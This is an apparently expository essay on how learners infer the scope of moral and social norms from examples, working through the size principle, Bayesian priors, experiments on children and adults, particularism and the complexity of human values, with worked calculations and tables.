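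Many everyday wrongs are failures to act. May lists unpaid debts, unwashed dishes, missed apologies and forgotten birthdays, and adults also scold children for not tidying up and not saying thank you. These examples are consistent with the size principle, which supports a broad rule as soon as a learner hears of an omission that breaks it. But counting acts and omissions across all rules is not enough. The argument can explain why people think a particular rule excludes omissions only if almost all the violations of that rule that children hear about are acts.

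### Whether adults sample violations at random

Adults react to the violations they notice, and a child walking past litter is easy to miss. Suppose again that people drop litter and walk past it equally often, but that the keeper notices every drop and only one walk-past in ten. Even if he objects equally to both, ten out of eleven scoldings will be for dropping. Each scolding for dropping therefore raises the odds of the narrow rule by a factor of only 1.1. Starting from even odds, a learner who understood this would need 25 such scoldings to favour the narrow rule by ten to one, whereas four would be enough if the keeper noticed everything. A child who didn't allow for the walk-pasts the keeper misses would reach the narrow rule too quickly. That is a problem for Nichols's claim that the inference is rational, but not for his claim that children make it.

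The argument fits deliberate teaching better. A teacher who knows the rule and wants to convey it would include an example of a failure to act if the rule forbade any. Nichols uses this assumption about teachers, known as pedagogical sampling, to explain why people think that whatever is not forbidden is permitted. According to Paladino's (2023) review of the book, the assumption predicts that learners who hear only prohibitions will infer that everything else is allowed, and that learners who hear only permissions will infer that everything else is forbidden. The assumption hardly applies to a keeper who shouts "don't!" across a park, because the keeper did not choose the example.

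### Experiments with unfamiliar rules

*Learning social rules* (2016), a blog post about a paper by Nichols and colleagues, describes experiments in which participants learned new rules from examples of people breaking them. When every example was an act that caused some outcome, participants extended the rule to other acts and other outcomes, but not to failing to prevent an outcome. They applied the rule to such omissions only when the examples included some.

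In *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, Ayars and Nichols (2017) found that participants inferred a rule about acts from a single example. One example multiplies the odds only once, so the size principle can explain this only if the broad rule seems to cover many more cases than the narrow one. Otherwise, participants must have expected a rule about acts from the start. Ayars and Nichols think they did, and that they had learned this overhypothesis, an expectation about what kind of rule is likely, from other rules, most of which concern acts. If Ayars and Nichols are right, much of the preference in adults comes from the prior after all. Adults have also known the difference between doing and allowing for years, so these experiments can't establish how a child first draws it.

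Partington and colleagues tested the size principle more directly, although they studied whom a rule covers, not whether it covers omissions. They told 480 adults about an island with about 100 inhabitants from two invented groups, Hibbles and Glerks. Roughly 35 per cent of each group wore a ribbon. The researchers showed a video in which four ribbon-wearers from one group were each labelled "against the rule". Participants then judged whether a ribbon-wearer from the other group was breaking the rule too. The researchers varied the share of islanders who belonged to the sampled group. If that share is β, four examples from the group are β⁴ times as likely under a rule for everyone as under a rule for that group alone. When β is one half, that is 1/16, so a learner with no initial preference between the two rules would give the inclusive rule a probability of 6 per cent.

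| Share of islanders in the sampled group | Probability of the inclusive rule for an unbiased learner | Adults who applied the rule to the other group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | under 1% | 28% |
| 50% | 6% | 39% |
| 80% | 29% | 48% |

Adults responded to group size in the direction the size principle predicts. This counts against the view that people automatically confine a rule to the group they see it applied to, because the groups and their labels were the same throughout. But the adults were far more willing than the unbiased learner to extend the rule. Partington and colleagues conclude that people may start with a bias towards inclusive rules.

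No single bias of that kind would produce all three figures. The prior would have to favour the inclusive rule by about 240 to 1 to give 28 per cent in the smallest group, but only by about 2 to 1 to give 48 per cent in the largest. The numbers fit better if participants had no such bias and discounted the evidence. A learner who gave all four examples together about 0.6 times the weight of one random draw would arrive at 28, 40 and 47 per cent. Participants may reasonably have doubted that the experimenter chose the examples at random. Some inclusive bias probably exists as well, since adults applied the rule to outsiders about 70 per cent of the time in a further condition where the island had only one group and group size could not matter.

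Partington and colleagues repeated the 20 and 80 per cent conditions with 120 children. Children aged seven and eight confined the rule to the sampled group in 33 per cent of usable trials when that group was the minority, and in 18 per cent when it was the majority. Children aged five and six mostly applied the rule to everyone in both conditions, although their answers were more sensitive to group size when they described the rule in their own words. The younger children's results are hard for Nichols to explain, because children show a subtle understanding of rules from about the age of three. Young children don't seem to have trouble with sampling in general. In a 2010 study, three- and four-year-olds who watched someone pick blue flowers from a box of mostly red circles inferred that the person liked blue flowers.

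### Who chose the candidate rules

Partington and colleagues' model has only two hypotheses, that the rule applies to the sampled group or that it applies to everybody. A real learner has many more. If everyone the keeper scolded happened to be a child, and every scolding happened in the afternoon, then "children must not drop litter in the afternoon" fits the examples and is narrower than "nobody may drop litter". Partington and colleagues repeat Xu and Tenenbaum's warning that if every logically possible rule starts out equally probable, the size principle favours the rule that covers only the observed examples, and the learner never generalises.

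Something else must therefore counteract the size principle, and a simplicity prior is one candidate. It lowers the prior probability of a rule limited to "children in the afternoon", because the limit adds two clauses. Whether it also favours a rule against causing an outcome over a rule against allowing it depends on the primitives of the language in which the rules are expressed. "Do not cause litter" is short if the language has a primitive for "cause". If the language describes only the state of the lawn, "no litter" is shorter, and the learner has to add a clause about who put the litter there to express the rule against causing it.

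Nichols takes the concepts of agent, cause, intention and wrongness as given, and accepts that his theory doesn't explain how children acquire them. The first three are modest assumptions, since children need them to make sense of anything people do. Wrongness is harder to justify this way, but the theory needs it, because a child who had no idea that acts could be forbidden couldn't work out the scope of a prohibition.

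### The moral grammar hypothesis

John Mikhail, a philosopher and legal scholar, has given the fullest defence of the view that moral distinctions are innate. He developed John Rawls's suggestion that moral judgment resembles the use of language as Noam Chomsky described it. Chomsky argued that children master grammar from too little evidence to have learned it from that evidence alone, so much of its structure must be innate. Kürthy (2019), in *"Ought Implies Can" as a Principle of the Moral Faculty*, describes the moral counterpart as a specialised mental system that applies its principles to a representation of an action, such as a bored boy pulling a girl's hair for fun, and returns a verdict. *Early ethics* lists three principles that researchers attribute to this moral grammar: harm by action is worse than the same harm by omission, harm through physical contact is worse than harm without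 it, and harm as a means to a goal is worse than harm as a side effect.

One argument for a moral grammar is that people can judge endlessly many actions they have never come across, so they must be applying general principles rather than consulting a list. Nichols can accept this, because he too thinks moral judgment uses structured rules. He and the nativists disagree about where the principles come from. Nativists argue that children get too little evidence to learn them, and Partington and colleagues concede that adults rarely teach the full scope of a rule.

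The size principle answers that argument for simple cases by explaining how a learner can get from a few examples to a narrow rule without being told what the rule excludes. Nativists have two good replies. First, they claim that learning is an improbable explanation of how children actually develop, and a model of how children could learn does not refute that. Second, the moral knowledge they want to explain includes self-defence, duress, honest mistakes, the duty to rescue and the ban on unreasonable risks. Judging whether a risk was unreasonable requires comparing an act with its alternatives, and nested sets of examples do not help much with that.

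Nichols's best evidence against an innate preference for rules about acts is that experience can change the preference. Ayars and Nichols found that participants who had just learned several rules against allowing an outcome were more likely to assume that the next rule also prohibited allowing one. But an innate preference could also be adjustable, just as experience settles word order in Chomsky's own theory. A better test would compare children whose carers often reprimand them for omissions with children whose carers seldom do. If Nichols is right, the first group should distinguish doing from allowing later or less sharply. If the distinction comes from a fixed innate grammar, both groups should draw it at about the same age.

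### Following rules and revising them

The size principle explains what people think a rule forbids, but not why they obey it. A visitor can learn exactly whom a taboo covers without feeling any motivation to observe it. Nichols argues in his book that even a basic mental representation of a rule motivates people to follow it, because people are built to follow rules in general. The participants who waited at an unenforced red light in the experiment by Gächter and colleagues are consistent with this view, though they may also have been responding to what they thought others expected. Paladino notes that Nichols admits his proposal about motivation goes beyond the evidence.

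Reward and punishment may supply some of the motive. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* cites experiments in which people rated faces or music and then learned whether others agreed. Agreement activated the brain's reward system. Nichols doubts that children learn rules this way, because parents can tell them the rule. May thinks both matter, because parents say "don't lie" and children learn from experience that white lies go unpunished. Consequences also affect how much adults rely on rules. Maier, Cheung and Lieder (2025), in *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*, gave 2,328 people a series of 13 realistic dilemmas in which a moral rule favoured one choice and cost–benefit reasoning favoured the other. As participants saw the results of their decisions, they shifted towards whichever approach had been producing better outcomes.

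*Learning social rules* raises a different objection, that someone can learn a rule correctly without asking what it is for. A person who grows up where only men vote would be right to infer that the local rule covers only men. She might then notice that no sensible purpose of voting applies to men alone. Nichols partly answers this objection by separating whether people learned a rule rationally from whether the rule serves their goals. He argues that rules about acts often serve people's goals, partly because they are easier to follow and enforce than rules about outcomes. He also points out that people can adopt more inclusive rules when they get different evidence.

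May doubts that new examples of violations explain the most striking cases of moral change. American attitudes towards gay people improved within a few decades, across age groups and religious denominations, though no authority had announced that "love thy neighbour" now included gay people. He thinks a larger factor was that people already loved a daughter, friend or colleague who then came out, and could not reconcile that love with rejecting other gay people.

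## How the same evidence yields different norms under different priors

A commuter who passes the park only on wet mornings sees people walk round the lawn. "Never cross", "not when wet" and "not on wet mornings" all forbid crossing at those times, so a detour is equally probable under each rule, and seeing one doesn't change the toy grammar's odds of 64 to 8 to 1. After a year of detours, the commuter, who started with those odds, is still 88 per cent sure that nobody may ever cross. A friend who sees the same detours and reasons equally correctly, but who started by thinking the three rules equally likely, is still 33 per cent sure.

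Reprimands can change the odds between candidate rules if they are a random sample of the occasions on which the true rule forbids crossing. Suppose a quarter of all occasions are wet and, independently, half are mornings. "Never cross" covers every occasion, "not when wet" covers a quarter and "not on wet mornings" covers an eighth. By the size principle, each reprimand on a wet morning multiplies the weight of "not when wet" by four and the weight of "not on wet mornings" by eight, relative to "never cross". If it rained half the time, the factors would be only two and four, because a run of wet reprimands would be less of a coincidence under "never cross".

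| Reprimands, all on wet mornings | Never cross | Not when wet | Not on wet mornings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 | 8 | 1 |
| 1 | 64 | 32 | 8 |
| 2 | 64 | 128 | 64 |
| 3 | 64 | 512 | 512 |
| 4 | 64 | 2,048 | 4,096 |

Dividing each weight by its row total gives a probability. "Never cross", the broadest rule, is the most probable after one reprimand, at 62 per cent, and "not when wet" is the most probable after two, at 50 per cent. After three, "not when wet" and "not on wet mornings" are equally probable. After four, "not on wet mornings", the narrowest rule, is the most probable, at 66 per cent.

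A learner who starts with a uniform prior over the three rules favours the narrowest one after a single reprimand. The rules then have relative weights of 1, 4 and 8, so the narrowest has a posterior probability of 62 per cent.

A third learner has the simplicity prior, but also has "wet morning" as a single feature, perhaps because earlier rules made it worth storing. With five features to choose from, the two conditional rules are equally short, and the prior odds are 10 to 1 to 1. The weights are 10, 4 and 8 after one reprimand and 10, 16 and 64 after two. This learner therefore switches from the broadest rule to the narrowest after the second reprimand, and "not when wet" never has the highest weight.

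On a dry afternoon, only "never cross" forbids crossing. The three learners give these probabilities that crossing is forbidden then:

| Reprimands | Simplicity prior | Uniform prior | Simplicity prior with "wet morning" as a feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 33% | 83% |
| 1 | 62% | 8% | 45% |
| 2 | 25% | 1% | 11% |
| 3 | 6% | under 1% | 2% |
| 4 | 1% | under 1% | under 1% |

What they do depends on how much they mind a reprimand. If it is ten times as unpleasant as the detour, and a forbidden crossing always earns one, crossing is worthwhile once the probability that it is forbidden is below 10 per cent. The learner with the uniform prior then crosses after one reprimand and the other two after three. By the fourth reprimand, all three cross, but they still disagree about wet afternoons. The learner with the original simplicity prior thinks there is a 34 per cent chance that crossing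 is forbidden then, compared with 6 per cent for the other two.

A learner is more likely to notice that she has inferred too narrow a rule than too broad a one. If her rule is too narrow, she crosses when she shouldn't and somebody tells her off. With too broad a rule, she keeps to the gravel even on dry afternoons, and she never learns that nobody would have minded her crossing unless she sees other people do it.

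### Where the examples come from

Suppose the keeper who gives the reprimands works only in the mornings, so that all his reprimands fall then, whatever the rule is. During his shift, "not when wet" and "not on wet mornings" forbid crossing on the same occasions, so his reprimands can't favour either rule, and the odds stay at 8 to 1 for "not when wet". After four reprimands, the weights under the simplicity prior are 64, 2,048 and 256. A learner who knows about the shift gives "not when wet" a probability of 86 per cent, while a learner with the same prior who doesn't know about it gives "not on wet mornings" 66 per cent.

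The relevant size is therefore the number of forbidden occasions that could have produced an example. The learner can infer nothing from the absence of an occasion that could never have appeared in the sample. The commuter would make the same mistake if she treated the detours she sees as a random sample of forbidden occasions. After seeing a dozen walkers take the detour, she would be more than 99 per cent sure that the rule covers only wet mornings, even though her commute only lets her see detours in the morning.

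She would learn more by choosing the occasion herself. If she asks the keeper on a dry afternoon whether she may cross, a "no" eliminates both conditional rules and a "yes" eliminates "never cross", so either answer separates rules that a year of detours could not. The size principle does not apply because she chose the occasion, and only the answer depends on the rule.

### When data overwhelm a prior

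Each independent observation multiplies the odds between two rules by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation under one rule divided by its probability under the other. If the prior odds against the true rule are K to 1, and each observation favours it by a factor of r, the number of observations needed to bring the two rules level is

n = log K / log r

The number of observations needed to overcome a prior grows only with the logarithm of the prior odds, so a few informative observations can outweigh even a strong prior. A wet-morning reprimand favours "not on wet mornings" over "never cross" by a factor of eight, so two reprimands cancel prior odds of 64 to 1 for "never cross", and seven are enough to cancel odds of a million to one.

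If two rules agree on every case the learner observes, r is 1, its logarithm is zero, and no number of observations can distinguish them. The commuter can ignore this problem while she only needs to predict what people do on wet mornings, because all three rules give the same prediction. Once she has to act on an afternoon, what she does depends on her prior.

Rare exceptions are nearly as hard to learn. Suppose the norm lets people cross to help someone who has collapsed on the grass, which happens on one occasion in a thousand. Suppose also that this exception gives the rule one-eighth the prior probability of a flat "never cross". The rule with the exception covers 99.9 per cent of the occasions that the flat rule covers, so each reprimand raises its odds against the flat rule by a factor of only about 1.001. The learner needs about 2,080 reprimands before the two rules are equally probable.

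A newcomer learns more from watching people if somebody collapses, but the chance of her seeing that in a hundred visits is about 10 per cent. Even then, if one walker in ten would break the flat rule to help, and nine in ten would help if the rule allowed it, seeing one person cross favours the exception by nine to one, which only just outweighs the prior. Her belief about what is allowed in an emergency will therefore come almost entirely from her prior.

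More data can also make a learner confidently wrong if the hypothesis space doesn't include the true rule. Suppose the norm forbids crossing the lawn when the grass is wet or on weekends. The toy grammar can't express this because it has no "or". If a learner is choosing among the original three rules, one reprimand on a dry Saturday eliminates both conditional rules and leaves "never cross" with 100 per cent probability. Further reprimands can't lower that probability, so the learner will never cross on a dry Tuesday, even though the norm allows it.

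Dry weekdays make up 54 per cent of all occasions, so under "never cross" the chance that none of ten random reprimands would fall on one is about one in 2,100. Such a low probability suggests that the rule may be wrong, but Bayes' rule does not reveal this because it only compares the candidates with one another. A learner can check how probable the data are under the favoured rule and look for new rules when that probability is very low. The same check can expose a mistaken model of how people choose.

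### Expectations learned from other rules

A prior can itself be learned. Learners can form what the philosopher Nelson Goodman called overhypotheses in 1955. If someone draws marbles from several bags and finds a single colour in each, she can infer from one red marble in a new bag that the rest are probably red, even if no earlier bag contained red marbles. Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models*, argue that learning from examples is impossible without overhypotheses. They think some must be innate, and that hierarchical Bayesian models, which learn about individual categories and categories in general at the same time, can help explain how people acquire the others. One of their examples is the shape bias in word learning, the expectation that things with the same name have the same shape.

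The toy grammar can learn in this way too. Suppose the commuter has learned the rules of other parks, in which a condition appears ten times and is always "wet". If she started as though she had already met each of the four features once, the probability that her grammar picks "wet" rises from 1/4 to 11/14. The odds of "never cross" over "not when wet" drop from 8 to 1 to about 2.5 to 1. Her confidence that she must keep off the lawn on a dry afternoon, which no number of wet-morning walks past this park could have changed, drops from 88 to 71 per cent.

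Ayars and Nichols looked for this kind of learning in three studies. They distinguished act-based rules, which forbid producing an outcome, from consequence-based rules, which also forbid allowing it. In the first study, people who had learned three consequence-based rules were more likely to expect another consequence-based rule than people who had learned three act-based rules. On its own, this difference could have arisen just because learning three more act-based rules strengthened the second group's existing expectation that rules are act-based.

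The second study rules out that possibility, because everyone in it learned consequence-based rules. Participants who learned three of these rules were more likely to expect another than those who learned only one. In the third study, participants read examples of either act-based laws or strict-liability laws, which also cover accidents. Those who read the strict-liability laws were more likely to think that a new rule covered accidents too.

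How much three new rules should change a learner's expectations depends on which other rules she counts as relevant. A learner who considers every possible share of consequence-based rules equally likely expects the next rule to be consequence-based with a probability of 2/3 after one such rule and 4/5 after three. But adults have already learned many rules. If that experience carries the weight of 100 rules, ten of them consequence-based, three more consequence-based rules raise the probability from 10 per cent to only 13 per cent, a shift that would be hard to detect. Ayars and Nichols did detect a shift, so their participants probably treated the rules in the experiment as a separate family, much as a traveller might treat the rules of a new country. The studies are therefore good evidence that people can form overhypotheses about norms quickly, but weaker evidence that the everyday preference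 for act-based rules arose in the same way, because they do not trace how anyone acquired it.

Experience can also teach people whether to rely on moral rules at all. In the 13 dilemmas that Maier and colleagues set, participants changed more when cost–benefit reasoning kept producing good outcomes than when following rules did. Their starting preferences don't explain this, since 50 to 55 per cent chose the cost–benefit option in the first dilemma of each experiment. Maier and colleagues suggest that participants could practise cost–benefit reasoning as a single strategy 13 times, whereas the relevant moral rules differed between dilemmas. To learn from the success of rules, participants had to see "follow the rule" as the same strategy each time, because they could carry over a lesson only between cases that they grouped together.

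### Consensus and whether a norm holds universally

People also have expectations about whether a moral claim is true for everyone or only relative to a group or culture. Several experiments in *Rational learners and metaethics* (Ayars and Nichols, 2020) indicate that people infer this partly from how many others agree. *The Meta-Wisdom of Crowds* (Sytsma, Muldoon and Nichols) summarises the finding that people are more likely to treat a moral claim as universal when they hear that the vast majority agree with it than when a bare majority do.

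Nichols compares this to learning about the seasons, in an example that May describes. A child in Australia learns that July is a winter month, then hears people in films call it a summer month. She could decide that they are wrong, but a better explanation is that she and they are both right about their own hemispheres.

A small calculation shows why this is reasonable. Suppose that if a claim is universally true or false, each person judges it correctly 90 per cent of the time, and that if it is relative, every split of opinion is equally likely. Among 20 people, a split of 19 to 1 then favours universality by about 3 to 1, while a split of 11 to 9 favours relativity by about 1,800 to 1. Near-unanimity is only modest evidence that a norm is universal, because people with different standards may still agree. An even split is hard to explain if nearly everyone can find the right answer. If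 people were right only 60 per cent of the time, an even split would be much weaker evidence for relativity.

Suppose 75 per cent of people take one side of a dispute and 25 per cent take the other. Sytsma and colleagues point out that we tend to think the minority is mistaken if the dispute is scientific, but has different tastes if the dispute is about whether a piece of music is beautiful. A learner whose prior is that norms are like scientific claims will therefore treat dissenters as noise and infer one norm, while a learner whose prior is that norms are like tastes will infer two.

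People who reject universality don't necessarily accept every position. In the last of their studies on consensus, Ayars and Nichols found that these people still regarded highly unusual positions as mistaken. Seasons are similar, since the correct answer depends on the hemisphere. If 49 per cent of people say it is summer, 49 per cent say it is winter and 2 per cent say it is autumn, the last group is probably wrong.

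Sytsma and colleagues simulated how these expectations affect a population. Each of 1,000 agents held an opinion on a yes-or-no question and a belief about whether the answer was universal or relative. They repeatedly sampled one another's opinions. Agents who thought the answer universal switched sides if they estimated that at least 70 per cent of the population disagreed with them, while those who thought it relative did not. Agents could also change their minds about universality, becoming relativists when opinion looked evenly split and universalists when it looked nearly unanimous.

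When everyone started as a universalist, the population quickly settled on one answer unless opinion was almost evenly split at the start. When everyone started as a relativist, it settled only if the initial chance of a "yes" was below 32 per cent or above 64 per cent. A universalist population could therefore reach a shared norm while a relativist population with the same initial opinions remained in disagreement. The agents were designed to follow these rules, and it is an open question whether people's views about universality change their moral opinions in this way.

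If people do behave like this, consensus is weaker evidence than it looks. Becklloyd and Sytsma (2019), in *Simulating Metaethics*, object that inferring from consensus is rational only if people form their opinions largely independently. Suppose each person has a 60 per cent chance of being right. If ten people agree independently, their agreement favours their answer by 58 to 1. If nine of them copied the first, it favours the answer by only 3 to 2. When a population already believes a norm is universal, that belief may produce the agreement that seems to confirm it. A learner who counts opinions therefore also has to consider how people formed them.

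### Whether children expect a rule to bind outsiders

Partington and colleagues asked adults and children whether a rule about ribbons extended from one group of islanders to another group, and to a visiting creature called a Zorg. When the violations came from groups making up 20, 50 and 80 per cent of the island, adults applied the rule to the visitor 42, 48 and 53 per cent of the time, respectively. These rates were 14, 9 and 5 percentage points higher than for the other group of islanders.

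This is odd if the only candidates are a rule for one group and a rule for everyone, since any rule that bound the visitor would then bind the whole island. It makes more sense if some participants thought the second group was exempt. Members of that group were also wearing ribbons and could have appeared among the violations, but none did. The visitor could not have been sampled, so its absence from the violations was no evidence that it was exempt.

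The children extended the rule to the other group of islanders far more often than an unbiased learner would. They did so 52 per cent of the time when the violations came from a group making up 20 per cent of the island, and 55 per cent when that group made up 80 per cent. When the group was the 20 per cent minority, five- and six-year-olds extended the rule 66 per cent of the time, seven- and eight-year-olds 38 per cent and adults 28 per cent. When the researchers asked the children what the rule was, 55 per cent of the interpretable answers stated a rule for everyone, such as "no hats allowed", and 38 per cent stated a rule for one group.

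Partington and colleagues conclude that an inclusive prior emerges early in childhood. As with the adults, its apparent strength depends on how much weight the children gave to the sampling. If they took all four examples to be random draws, the youngest children's 66 per cent implies prior odds of about 1,200 to 1 in favour of the inclusive rule. If they ignored the sizes of the groups, the same figure implies odds of only 2 to 1. The second reading fits better, because the children's answers overall hardly differed between the two conditions. Their averages match a learner who starts at about 5 to 4 in favour of the inclusive rule and gives the four examples together less than a tenth of the weight of one random draw.

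Earlier experiments seemed to show the opposite tendency. Partington and colleagues describe work by Roberts and colleagues in which children aged 3 to 12 heard that Hibbles eat red berries and Glerks eat purple ones. Most said it was not okay for a Glerk to eat a red berry. Psychologists have taken such results as evidence that children automatically tie norms to groups. Partington and colleagues reply that researchers should compare children's answers with what the evidence supports, not with chance. If every example concerns one group, even an unbiased learner should favour the narrow rule, so a majority of narrow answers does not reveal a bias. In a 2021 meta-analysis, *Is children's norm learning rational?*, they applied this standard to studies of 1,369 children and found that the children responded appropriately to the evidence. The berry experiments also gave children different evidence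 from the ribbon experiments, because they described what each group does instead of labelling individual violations.

Partington and colleagues suggest that an inclusive prior could itself be an overhypothesis, but it isn't obvious what experience would teach it, since most rules bind only some people. For example, only cashiers may take money from the till, and adults may stay up later than children. A simplicity prior would produce an inclusive bias without any such experience, because "no ribbons" is shorter than "no ribbons for Glerks". But it would not explain a 2012 finding by Schmidt and colleagues, which Partington and colleagues cite, that young children apply moral norms to everyone but conventional norms only to the group. Restricting a rule to one group adds the same length whether the rule is moral or conventional, so children must also have some expectation about which kinds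 of norm bind outsiders.

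## Whether human norms and values have short descriptions

A simplicity prior helps a learner only if the norms it is learning have short descriptions. People who say that morality is simple may mean that each norm is short, that a community's whole body of norms is short, or that people reach moral verdicts by a short procedure. One of these claims can be true when another is false. In a large multiplication table or a telephone directory, each entry is short but the whole is long. A few lines of code can generate the entire table, but no program much shorter than the directory can generate the directory, because people's names don't predict their numbers.

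A short list of rules can also depend on knowledge that isn't in the list. *When rules are over-ruled* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024) mentions a Boston high school that for many years had only two rules, "be kind" and "no roller skating in the hallways". The University of Massachusetts Boston gives its students a 51-page book of regulations. The high school could manage with two rules partly because its pupils already knew a great deal about kindness. The philosopher Bernard Gert's ten rules of common morality, which *MoVa* (2025) lists, also rely on outside knowledge. "Do not break the law" is only five words long, but people have to know what the law says to follow it.

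### Silly rules

*Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) calls a rule silly if following it brings no direct material benefit to anyone else. The people who follow such a rule may still care a great deal about it. Among the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil, men use only dark feathers on their arrows, smoke the feathers over a grill and keep the finished arrows warm. Ethnographers counted 402 arrows carried on nine foraging trips, and the men used only nine of those arrows. One man makes longer arrows with bright feathers. The others mock him, and he is the only man who does not socialise with the rest of the village.

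"Use dark feathers" is a short rule, but if the choice between dark and bright is arbitrary, nothing else a learner knows will predict it. The rule therefore adds a full bit to the description of Awá customs. A hundred arbitrary choices among eight options each would add 300 bits, and no choice of description language could reduce that on average. To test whether language models can learn norms from a community, *Reading the Room* (2026) uses 48 arbitrary norms that the models could not have known in advance, such as writing more than 400 words.

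Real customs usually have some connection to one another. The Awá associate bright feathers with the world of spirits and ancestors, and fire with masculinity and divinity. A learner who knew this might guess several of their rules about arrows at once, so the rules would have a shorter description together than if each were described separately.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used simulations to explain why groups have so many of these rules. In their model, a potential rule-breaker complies only if a bystander is willing to punish. Membership of a group is worthwhile only if enough members punish, and silly rules give people more chances to find out how many do. If 90 per cent of interactions involve silly rules, members observe ten bystanders in the time it would otherwise take to observe one. When silly rules reduced payoffs very little, groups with many of them were more likely to survive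 if their members became too pessimistic about enforcement, and broke up faster if punishers really had become too scarce. But when signalling their willingness to punish reduced punishers' payoffs by 0.02 per interaction, compared with a reward of 1 for the victim when someone enforced an important rule, groups with many silly rules soon collapsed. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) extends the idea to agents that learn by trial and error.

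The explanation for silly rules is therefore short, but a newcomer cannot work out from it which feathers to use. She needs examples or instruction to learn that, and a simplicity prior helps her only with each rule individually.

### Particularism and the complexity of value

Silly rules make the list of norms long, but the rest of morality might still follow from a few principles. Moral particularists doubt that it does. Jonathan Dancy, the main contemporary proponent of particularism, holds that there are few, if any, true moral principles and that moral reasoning does not need them, according to Nate Jackson's *John Dewey and the Possibility of Particularist Moral Education*. One argument for particularism is that the same consideration can count for an act in one case and against it in another. Pleasure usually counts in an act's favour, but a bully's pleasure in tormenting a classmate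 makes the act worse.

This argument isn't enough by itself, because a short rule can produce the same pattern. Under the rule "red or square, but not both", being red counts towards membership for a circle and against it for a square. A particularist therefore has to show that the reversals follow no rule, which examples of reversals cannot do.

John McDowell claims that a person who did not share our evaluative outlook might be unable to see what all the acts we call cruel have in common. Philosophers call this shapelessness, which *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (Tsu, 2012) defines as the thesis that the actions to which a moral concept correctly applies have no natural commonality. If McDowell is right, "do not be cruel" is a short rule for a learner who has "cruel" as a primitive, but a learner limited to non-evaluative terms has no short way to express it. The toy grammar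 for the lawn had a mild form of this problem before it gained "damages the lawn" as a feature.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argues that human values have high Kolmogorov complexity, meaning that no short program specifies them. He calls this thesis the complexity of value. On his account, evolution gave people many separate desires that do not reduce to a single one such as happiness. He also argues that leaving out even one component of human values could be disastrous. In a 2009 essay, he imagines a mind that has almost all human values but lacks a dislike of boredom, and so spends the rest of time replaying a single excellent experience.

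Yudkowsky's claims about the length of a description of human values and the danger of leaving something out need different evidence. The necessary length is an open question, and a description could be far too long for a programmer to write by hand but still short enough to learn from plentiful data. The danger of leaving something out does not depend on length. A model without a term for boredom might predict nearly all of a person's everyday choices, because everyday life never offers the chance to repeat one experience forever. The term would then save almost no bits on the observed data, so a simplicity prior could lead the learner to drop it. Good predictions of ordinary behaviour are therefore weak evidence that a short description of values is safe to act on in extraordinary circumstances.

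### Whether learners need a pattern

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith reply to the particularists in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*. Suppose we judge that someone acted wrongly because she broke a promise. We then learn that she had to break it to save a life, and decide that she acted rightly. Finally we learn that many more people died as a result, and return to our first verdict. Each time, we change our verdict because of new descriptive information. Jackson, Pettit and Smith argue that people could not learn words such as "right" from a limited number of cases and apply them to new ones unless the cases had some descriptive pattern in common.

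Particularists can accept that there is a pattern but deny that anyone could state it as a short rule. People recognise a friend's face from new angles and in new light, but nobody can write down the rule they use. Many particularists compare moral knowledge to perception, although Benedict Smith, in *Particularism, Perception and Judgement*, thinks the comparison causes them problems. The argument from learning therefore shows at most that the pattern is finite, and a finite pattern might still take millions of numbers to describe.

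Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge make the stronger claim that a person of practical wisdom has internalised a "finite and manageable set" of principles that codify all of morality. They say this best explains how she can know what to do in a wide range of situations. *Explaining Moral Knowledge* (2014) replies that particularists may be able to explain her knowledge too, once we separate the different things that need explaining.

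A rough calculation suggests the limits of the argument from learning. Suppose a child hears ten yes-or-no moral verdicts a day for ten years. Each verdict provides at most one bit of information, so together they provide at most 36,500 bits, about the size of an 800-word plain text file. If these verdicts were her only evidence, what she learned could be specified in at most that many bits, given what she already knew. But she may already have known a great deal, including how to read other people's feelings, and she also learns from stories and conversation. So the particularist can be right that the complete pattern needs a very long description, while the part a child has to learn from moral verdicts needs only a fairly short one.

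### A few weighted principles

Models of moral judgement offer a more direct test, because researchers can count how many numbers a model needs and check how well it predicts. Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, model how people trade off the welfare of others. Without any principles, a learner would have to find out separately how much each person cares about each other person. In a society of 20 people, that is 380 numbers. Their model instead gives each person six weights, for herself, her kin, her in-group, all people, those with whom she exchanges favours, and members of a wider cooperative group. The value that person i places on person j is

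α(i, j) = φ(i, j) + Σ w(p) × f(p, i, j)

where the sum runs over the principles, w(p) is the weight that i gives to principle p, and f is 1 if the principle covers the pair and 0 if it doesn't. The term φ allows for anything that the principles leave out.

Suppose someone gives a weight of 0.3 to kin, 0.15 to her in-group and 0.05 to all people, and that φ is zero. She then values a cousin in her group at 0.5, a stranger in her group at 0.2 and an outsider at 0.05. An observer who knows the weights can predict how she will treat another cousin. The learner in the model also assumes that members of a group have similar weights, so it can learn about the others by observing one member.

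In simulations with up to 2,000 observed decisions, most of them by the learner's own kin and in-group, the learner quickly worked out the weights of those people but remained unsure about members of the other group. The simulated agents did have six weights, so these results show that a learner could acquire such a theory, but not that people hold one.

The model may also explain how loving one member of a group could change someone's view of the whole group, as May describes. She could treat that member as an exception, with a large φ, or give more weight to a principle that covers everyone in the group. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues propose that people adjust their weights to reduce the inconsistency that such exceptions create. Changing one weight also takes a shorter description than storing an exception for every member she comes to like.

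### Simple models and neural networks on the Moral Machine

The Moral Machine was a website that asked people whom a driverless car should kill when it could not avoid killing someone. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) used about 15 million of these decisions to compare simple choice models with a neural network that had over 3,000 parameters. Every decision involved an empty car and two sets of pedestrians. The simplest models scored each side of the road using either a value for each of 20 types of character or two principles, a penalty for swerving and a penalty for crossing illegally. A hybrid model used both, so it had only 22 parameters. All the choice models turned scores into probabilities with the noisy-rationality formula.

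| Model | Decisions predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Two principles | 63.0% |
| Values for 20 types of character | 71.9% |
| Both (hybrid) | 75.6% |
| Hybrid with six added comparisons, such as human versus animal | 76.0% |
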